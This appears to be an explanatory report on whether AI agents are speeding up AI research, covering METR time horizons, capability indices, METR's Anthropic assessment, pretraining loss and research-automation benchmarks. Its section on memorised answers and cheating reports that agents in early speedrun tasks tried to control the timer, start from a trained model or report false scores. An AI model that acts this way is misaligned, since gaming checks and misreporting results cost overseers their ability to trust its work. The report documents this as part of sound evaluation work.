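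The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people, some of which rest on few attempts or on guesses. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the attempts at which people failed raised them by 28–47%. One possible bias remains untested: if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short and the true growth has been faster than estimated.

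Growth by the same multiple doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't account for the later growth from hours to a week, because difficulty rose steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes.

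### Running out of hard tasks

METR has too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had prioritised poorly in a more open-ended task.

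Harder tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time METR had built such a set, it might be too easy for the best models.

Outside evaluators therefore rely more on what companies tell them. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

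Saturation casts doubt on exact figures for the newest models, but it gives little reason to doubt that they have improved, because a test that every model passes understates the differences between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's updated task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Contests such as the speedrun also avoid saturation, because there is always a faster time to aim for.

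### Memorised answers and cheating

A public contest has a different weakness, which is that models may have read the winning solutions during training. When METR started some agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records. GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was recalling anything, but several of its changes also closely resembled those in later records. METR left these runs out of its main results.

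The main runs started from the March 2026 record, which is later than the training data of every model except Opus 4.8. METR also tested each model for knowledge of later records and found none. Direct copying is therefore unlikely, but a developer could still have trained its model specifically on the speedrun, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said publicly whether it did. Starting from a recent record also has a drawback, because other agents are more likely to have already found the easy improvements in newer code.

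In early versions of the task, agents also tried to cheat by controlling the timer, starting from a model that was already trained, or reporting a false score. METR moved the timing and scoring into files that the agents could not edit. Companies that automate research need similar protections, which are harder to build when the goal is less precise than a measured time.

### Do the results carry over to real research?

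The speedrun trains a model with 124 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), while Kimi K2 has about a trillion. An improvement that helps at one size can be useless at another. Muon shows that an idea from a toy problem can matter at full scale, but humans invented it, and it is deeper than anything agents have contributed to the speedrun so far.

Agents also do worse on ordinary work than their test scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

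The most sweeping criticism comes from the writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when Naam compares the same models on both sides.

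These ratios probably exaggerate the problem. The 26.7-hour time horizon was converted from a capability index, not measured directly by METR. The 80% threshold is also very hard to meet on real work, because some jobs that employees give an agent may be impossible, an objection that Naam acknowledges. If a quarter of jobs of every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% even on the shortest ones.

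But Naam is right that tests favour tasks that a program can score. This matters more if, as Pachocki says, current methods improve easily measured abilities fastest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its employees assign.

METR has started to test the harder kind of work. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored by hand. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. It also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so an evaluation can presumably meet the bar without being useful. Models are improving at this work too, but from a much lower starting point, and Matt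 Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

How much this gap slows research depends on how much of the research can be checked cheaply. METR expects that some frontier work can be checked cheaply, such as making a finished model run more efficiently or improving the later stages of training. But a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to find out whether a new method for the main training run works.

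## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

If coding agents speed up research, a company's models should improve faster than they did before it had the agents. Checking this requires a measure that covers several years of models. Few benchmarks do, because older ones have become too easy for current models, and most 2023 models would score close to zero on a test that is hard now. METR's time horizon covers a wider range, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Most of the evidence on the overall pace therefore comes from capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score.

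### How a capability index works

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* described it in spring 2026 as combining 37 benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also uses private benchmarks.

An index of this kind rests on a statistical model of test results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that it built from mathematics benchmarks:

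P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models' scores can be compared even if they were tested on different questions, as long as results from other models link those tests.

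When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. An ability one unit above the difficulty raises the chance to 73%, and three units above raises it to 95%. A fourth unit adds only about three percentage points, so results on an old, easy benchmark barely distinguish one strong model from another. On a harder benchmark, the same step might take a model from 50% to 73%. The index can therefore keep rising as long as people keep writing harder tests.

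Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The size of a point is arbitrary, but the choice doesn't affect how two slopes compare, because changing the units multiplies both by the same number.

Uneven stretching of the scale is a more serious problem. Fithian found that METR's time horizons rise too easily between two and 30 minutes, so models that improve steadily will seem to speed up as they cross that range. Anthropic's models crossed it between March 2024 and March 2025, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the apparent acceleration in that year. An index can also hide a real change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that index scores may tend to form straight lines because benchmark designers react to new models and developers react to new benchmarks.

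### Testing for a change in pace

A simple way to measure a speed-up is to fit one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. The result can depend heavily on the date. In April 2026, Anthropic published AECI trends that included its new model, Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, released a few months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Very few models came after the later break, so Mythos Preview almost alone determined the second slope.

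Two lines also always fit past data at least as well as one, even if the bend is only noise. In a study published in April 2026, Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores, because noise doesn't continue and a curve that follows it predicts badly. The study used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch AI tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data only (up to June 2024 for the ECI), measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process.

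Epoch AI also checked whether dropping individual results would change which curve came out best. In some versions of the analysis, it filled in a score for every day between releases, because otherwise a company that releases models more often can seem to be improving faster.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, rather than from a single line. Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't establish a precise rate.

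On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted progress best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Companies have worked hard on both, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

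### An acceleration without coding agents

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged was flat throughout 2024. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, estimates that progress on the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding help made any difference to researchers. Popst doubts that anyone at an AI company worked faster because of AI before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in September 2025.

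The pace of AI progress therefore roughly doubled once with little or no help from the feedback loop. A second speed-up could have a similar cause, so its timing alone is weak evidence that coding agents produced it.

Popst also thinks that companies are scaling up compute-heavy new methods from a very low starting point, which would make the acceleration temporary. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total. Once it takes half, doubling it adds 50%. A company can therefore increase reinforcement learning very quickly for a year or two, and after that only about as fast as its whole supply of chips grows. dprkay suspects that the share is already so high that doubling it again may be impossible.

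### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the most thorough outside attempt to find out whether AI is speeding up research at one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

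METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely largely on Anthropic's measurements.

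METR's main public evidence is the AECI. It compared the growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of data and method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

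An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic progressed nearly twice as fast as before. The confidence interval reflects the scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. The range in the second row shows how much the estimate changes with the method, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then and make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In that case, including those companies' models could distort the comparison, and 1.9 might still be about right for Anthropic. METR's published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

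METR's overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this restriction and described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's evidence shows much less about whether the models are improving twice as fast at choosing research problems. The judgment also may not have been unanimous, since Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

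### How much METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. On the main estimate, Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its old level. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old level. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure.

The guess applies to autumn 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. The two statements are compatible, because a new method can raise the pace for a few months, and better agents can become the main cause as its effect fades.

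Most of METR's reasons for the 80% are secret. Cotra, who had not seen the full version, notes that Anthropic redacted the grounds for attributing the acceleration to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence on this point. METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, an important alternative explanation.

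Several other explanations remain. Tadepalli's argument about extra chips is about experiment compute, which can grow faster even if training compute does not. Anthropic could also have moved training compute from one kind of training to another. METR could have checked this, because it saw separate figures for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning, but its public statement is about growth in total training compute.

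Hiring may have contributed too. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, by dprkay's count, two mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, though, so new staff would explain an acceleration only if they arrived faster than before or were unusually good. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, identified only as a "non-AI factor".

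Anthropic may also have got better at training for the kinds of tasks in its index, the AECI. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's ECI, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Coding and agent skills are the ones Anthropic most wants to sell, so the AECI could rise faster than its models' general ability. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do, but the company could still be tuning them more than it did in 2024. Even so, Todd would watch the AECI more closely than the ECI, because coding and agent skills matter most to the feedback loop.

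### Who changed their minds

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Lifland and colleagues were also surprised. The most aggressive forecast they had published less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times faster by November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

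Mowshowitz agreed that the pace had roughly doubled but saw little reason for surprise. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier and were too sensitive to the exact points on one chart. This is a fair criticism of anyone who changed a forecast by years because of the AECI alone, but Cotra and the AI Futures Project also gave weight to METR's judgment, which drew on evidence they could not see.

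*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) used OpenAI's records to argue that METR's conclusion was too strong. OpenAI's models were not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large gain too. In OpenAI's November data, researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This shows that using more AI doesn't automatically produce more experiments. It is weaker evidence about progress, because a chip shortage could hold the number of experiments steady while agents make each one more useful.

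### The Mythos jump

The most specific challenge to METR's reading is that Anthropic's models made one large jump, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at about the same rate as before. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's AECI score represented about six months of progress in two months.

At the time, Todd considered four explanations for the score. It might have been a fluke, especially as Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may only have been catching up. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. The model might have learned general skills that help with long tasks of every kind. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two most plausible and thought the staff's productivity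 gains were too small to explain the score.

Anthropic also confidently attributed the gains it had identified to human research. It said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that the AI models available at the time gave no significant help. It withheld the details from the public but gave outside reviewers more information.

Todd also reported an estimate that put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, which seemed to contradict the AECI. A reader replied that the estimate came from Anthropic's own scores, converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Both results therefore compared the same measurements with different trends, and Mythos could be far ahead of Anthropic's old trend while only matching the industry's.

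A one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index that used to rise 15 points a year rises 29 points in twelve months. A straight line fitted to that year is 1.9 times as steep as the old trend. If one unusually large model contributed five of those points, the remaining 24 are 1.6 times the old yearly rise. If it contributed all 14 extra points, the underlying pace has not changed, and the index should rise 15 points again next year.

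Newer models make it unlikely that the trend jumped once, at Mythos, and did not otherwise change. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way, but argues that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule this out. Their scores kept rising faster than the old trend, and helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times.

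The unreleased models add less information than their number implies. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which suggests they are earlier or later versions of the same models. dprkay had Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a moderately steeper trend fits quite well. The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the slope before it, or 1.69 times if the change starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos. dprkay now thinks the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and only recently reached about 2 times.

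This version of the jump hypothesis is closer to METR's view than it seems. Its new slope is 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, close to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution alone. Both sides then agree that Anthropic is improving considerably faster than it did before October 2025, and the size of the jump affects the past year's total. But dprkay's slopes come from a few models with wide error bars, and they don't show what caused the change.

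The trend for Opus models alone, without Mythos, rises 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake the larger models. dprkay suspects that Opus has been catching up by learning from Mythos's output, a method called distillation. If so, part of the recent rise is a delayed effect of the same jump.

METR's finding on compute doesn't rule out a jump due to model size, because a company can train one much larger model without changing its long-term growth in compute. Training compute already grows several-fold a year. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on that trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were far below it.

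The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole acceleration to AI. Training a model takes months, and researchers need time to learn to use a new one well, so Mythos can't have done much to speed up the development of models released around the same time. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored in line with the old trend. If the faster trend began in October 2025, something other than Mythos must have started it.

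### Late reasoning training

Reasoning models may have started the acceleration. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that the industry-wide acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast and passed those of its competitors, so for a while they were nearly the same as the industry's best scores. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast.

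OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. Agents in 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's gain, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's very similar gain should have a different cause. The cause might just be that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

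The hypothesis fits METR's own results well. If other companies had already sped up before October 2025, including their models should reduce the apparent acceleration, and it does, from 1.9 to 1.4. METR also says that non-AI factors probably played a part in late 2025. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its break, so a new training method can evidently sustain a faster pace for quite a while.

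The main difficulty is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation is right only if Anthropic waited until later in the year to scale up the new training. Anthropic could check this against its records of compute spent on reinforcement learning, which METR has seen but the public has not. METR presumably considered those records in arriving at its 80%, which is a reason to give its judgment more weight than an argument from public scores.

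### Evidence from pretraining

OpenAI has since released a different kind of measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reports the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Given text it has not seen before, a model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

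*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The break is far larger than the one in Anthropic's index, but much of it may come from how flat the first line is. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. The figures also may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new ones are longer, the loss would hide some of the progress made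 around the time of the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't show that AI caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation as the default hypothesis. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then succeeded in about March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use the chips and human ideas that had built up in the meantime to train several larger models in quick succession. That would produce a sharp bend in the curve at the right time without any help from agents, and the burst would not last because it would use up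 the old ideas.

General capability can also rise with almost no change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Epoch AI's capability scale, where GPT-5 is set at 150. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

The opposite has happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note of 5 December about why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, do not. METR proposes that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A reasoning model can make up for weaker pretraining by working through a problem at length, so better pretraining may raise its final score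 less than the loss would suggest. METR offers this as a hypothesis, and says such notes get less review than its usual reports. If it is right, the sevenfold figure greatly overstates the change in what OpenAI's models can do.

Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the company's loss curve alongside its index trends. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Like the AECI, both curves are weak evidence of AI's contribution, because they measure results, and companies can get the same results from people, chips or agents.

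### What outsiders can check

Direct evidence about causes would have to come from inside the companies, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR could also reveal that a redaction existed and whether a conclusion depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

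Brinsa objects that the public got a verdict without the evidence behind it. The objection is stronger because Anthropic's public and private statements had already differed in emphasis. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR had the access to examine this discrepancy for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

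Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, since much of the most informative evidence is hidden. But METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, and the redactions cover at least one explanation unrelated to AI, so readers can't assume that the full report would strengthen the public case.

Outsiders can check whether progress sped up much better than they can check why. Epoch AI publishes its index, and nostalgebraist could see Anthropic's change of pace in it without using the AECI or any unreleased models. The 80% figure, however, rests on METR's judgment alone. METR took no payment from Anthropic and its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so a bias towards a dramatic result is less likely. But METR is uncertain enough about the figure that a second team with the same access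 could reach a very different one.

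## What people still do, and how far that is from full recursive self-improvement

People at the leading AI companies still choose the research problems and decide which results to trust, whatever share of the recent acceleration is due to AI. How far AI is from full recursive self-improvement depends on how much of this work agents can take over.

### Four levels of automation

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Example |
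|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Writes snippets and answers questions | Everything else | Chatbots at Anthropic, 2023–2025 |
| Delegated tasks | Finishes a task by its own method | Set the task and check the result | Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs |
| Directed projects | Proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets them | Choose the problem and the measure of success | The agents' project on weak supervision |
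| Full recursive self-improvement | Designs and builds its successor | Nothing that the work depends on | None |

Anthropic compares the middle of this scale to an employee's career. A new engineer gets a specific job, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach. The most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can do the first two kinds of work but is still far behind people at choosing goals.

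Toner and colleagues rank the kinds of work involved in AI research, from engineering through experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warn that there may be little data on the highest one until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest tracking how long agents take to get from each level to the next.

Most present use is at the second level. Agents have reached the third in a few small projects with a clear score.

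### How agents do on real work

Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions by difficulty and has another Claude judge whether each one succeeded, meaning that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

Failing at one task in four matters more as the work gets longer. If an agent did five such tasks in a row and nobody stepped in, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.76⁵, or about 25%. This is a rough estimate, because agents repair some of their own failures. The judge may also overestimate success, because a session without corrections can mean that the user missed a mistake.

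OpenAI's definition of success is looser than Anthropic's because it allows people to help. Success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Many of those would count as failures under Anthropic's rule, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. That probably excludes a lot of exploratory research, where it can take weeks to learn whether an idea was any good.

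High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, but OpenAI measures that share in tokens, and a decision that redirects a month of work may take only one sentence. The company's plain statement that people still set the research priorities is better evidence of who directs the research.

People are handing coding over to AI much faster. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone there agrees. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will only review code, not write it.

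### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day making small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on 129 such decisions, taken from real sessions between January and March 2026. In each session, a researcher was investigating an open question, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, and took a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

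Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher on 51% of the 129 decisions. Mythos Preview did so on 64% in April 2026. The difference is about 17 decisions, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when it already knew that the researcher could have done better, which favors the models. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, which favors the researchers. The models won only about 20% of the time on this second set. With win rates of 64% on the first set and 20% on the second, a model would beat the researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were like those in the first set, which seems unlikely.

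A random sample of decisions would be fairer, but the judge would still have to guess where the model's suggestion would have led, since nobody tried it.

### Designing experiments

A newer benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), removes that guesswork by running the experiments. It separates research judgment from programming skill by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which decides what to try and interprets the results but cannot run any experiment code. A fixed Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment and reports back.

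The eight tasks include choosing training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits and with the same Coder, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

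The main result is a compute multiplier:

M = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

Both times are for reaching the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, M is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
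| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, even though the comparison favored the experts by setting the model's average over several runs against the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The estimate has a wide interval, mostly because of differences between the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure. The efficiency multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

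Final scores have risen less dramatically. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible if extra computing brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of computing time raises a score by 10%, for example, a model that finishes 10% ahead of the expert will have reached the expert's final score halfway through, which gives it a multiplier of 2. Models may therefore be getting much faster at matching experts' results, while improving on those results at a steadier rate.

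Models were also worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. In the strongest human attempts among the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A related skill is predicting an experiment's outcome, which lets a researcher skip running it. On 1,173 past experiments, models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. At the current rate, they would not close 90% of it until 2030.

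Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no inventions, meaning components that did not exist in the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either. Most of the experts combined known methods, and 8% of their submissions changed one substantially. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so this result doesn't distinguish models from people.

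Real research rarely comes with a ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts always had the score, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with them if they also had to work without it. Both models tested this way sensibly built their own evaluations. Even in this version, the Researcher is given the problem to solve, so TasteVal measures only one part of research judgment.

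### Running a whole project

The agents' project on weak supervision, published in April 2026, is the best-documented case at the third level. In it, a weak model teaches a stronger one, standing in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took five days to close 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct answers, while two researchers had closed 23% in seven days. The researchers tuned four methods from earlier research, whereas the agents could try anything, share code, and submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. The comparison therefore shows how well the whole system searched for methods more than how one agent's ideas compare with one person's.

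People defined the project by picking the problem, the two models, the data and the score. They chose a problem with a single objective measure because it suited automation. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. The agents did worse when people prescribed a detailed workflow.

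The best method also worked on other kinds of problems, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method closed 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. The method the team tried on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, improved results by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

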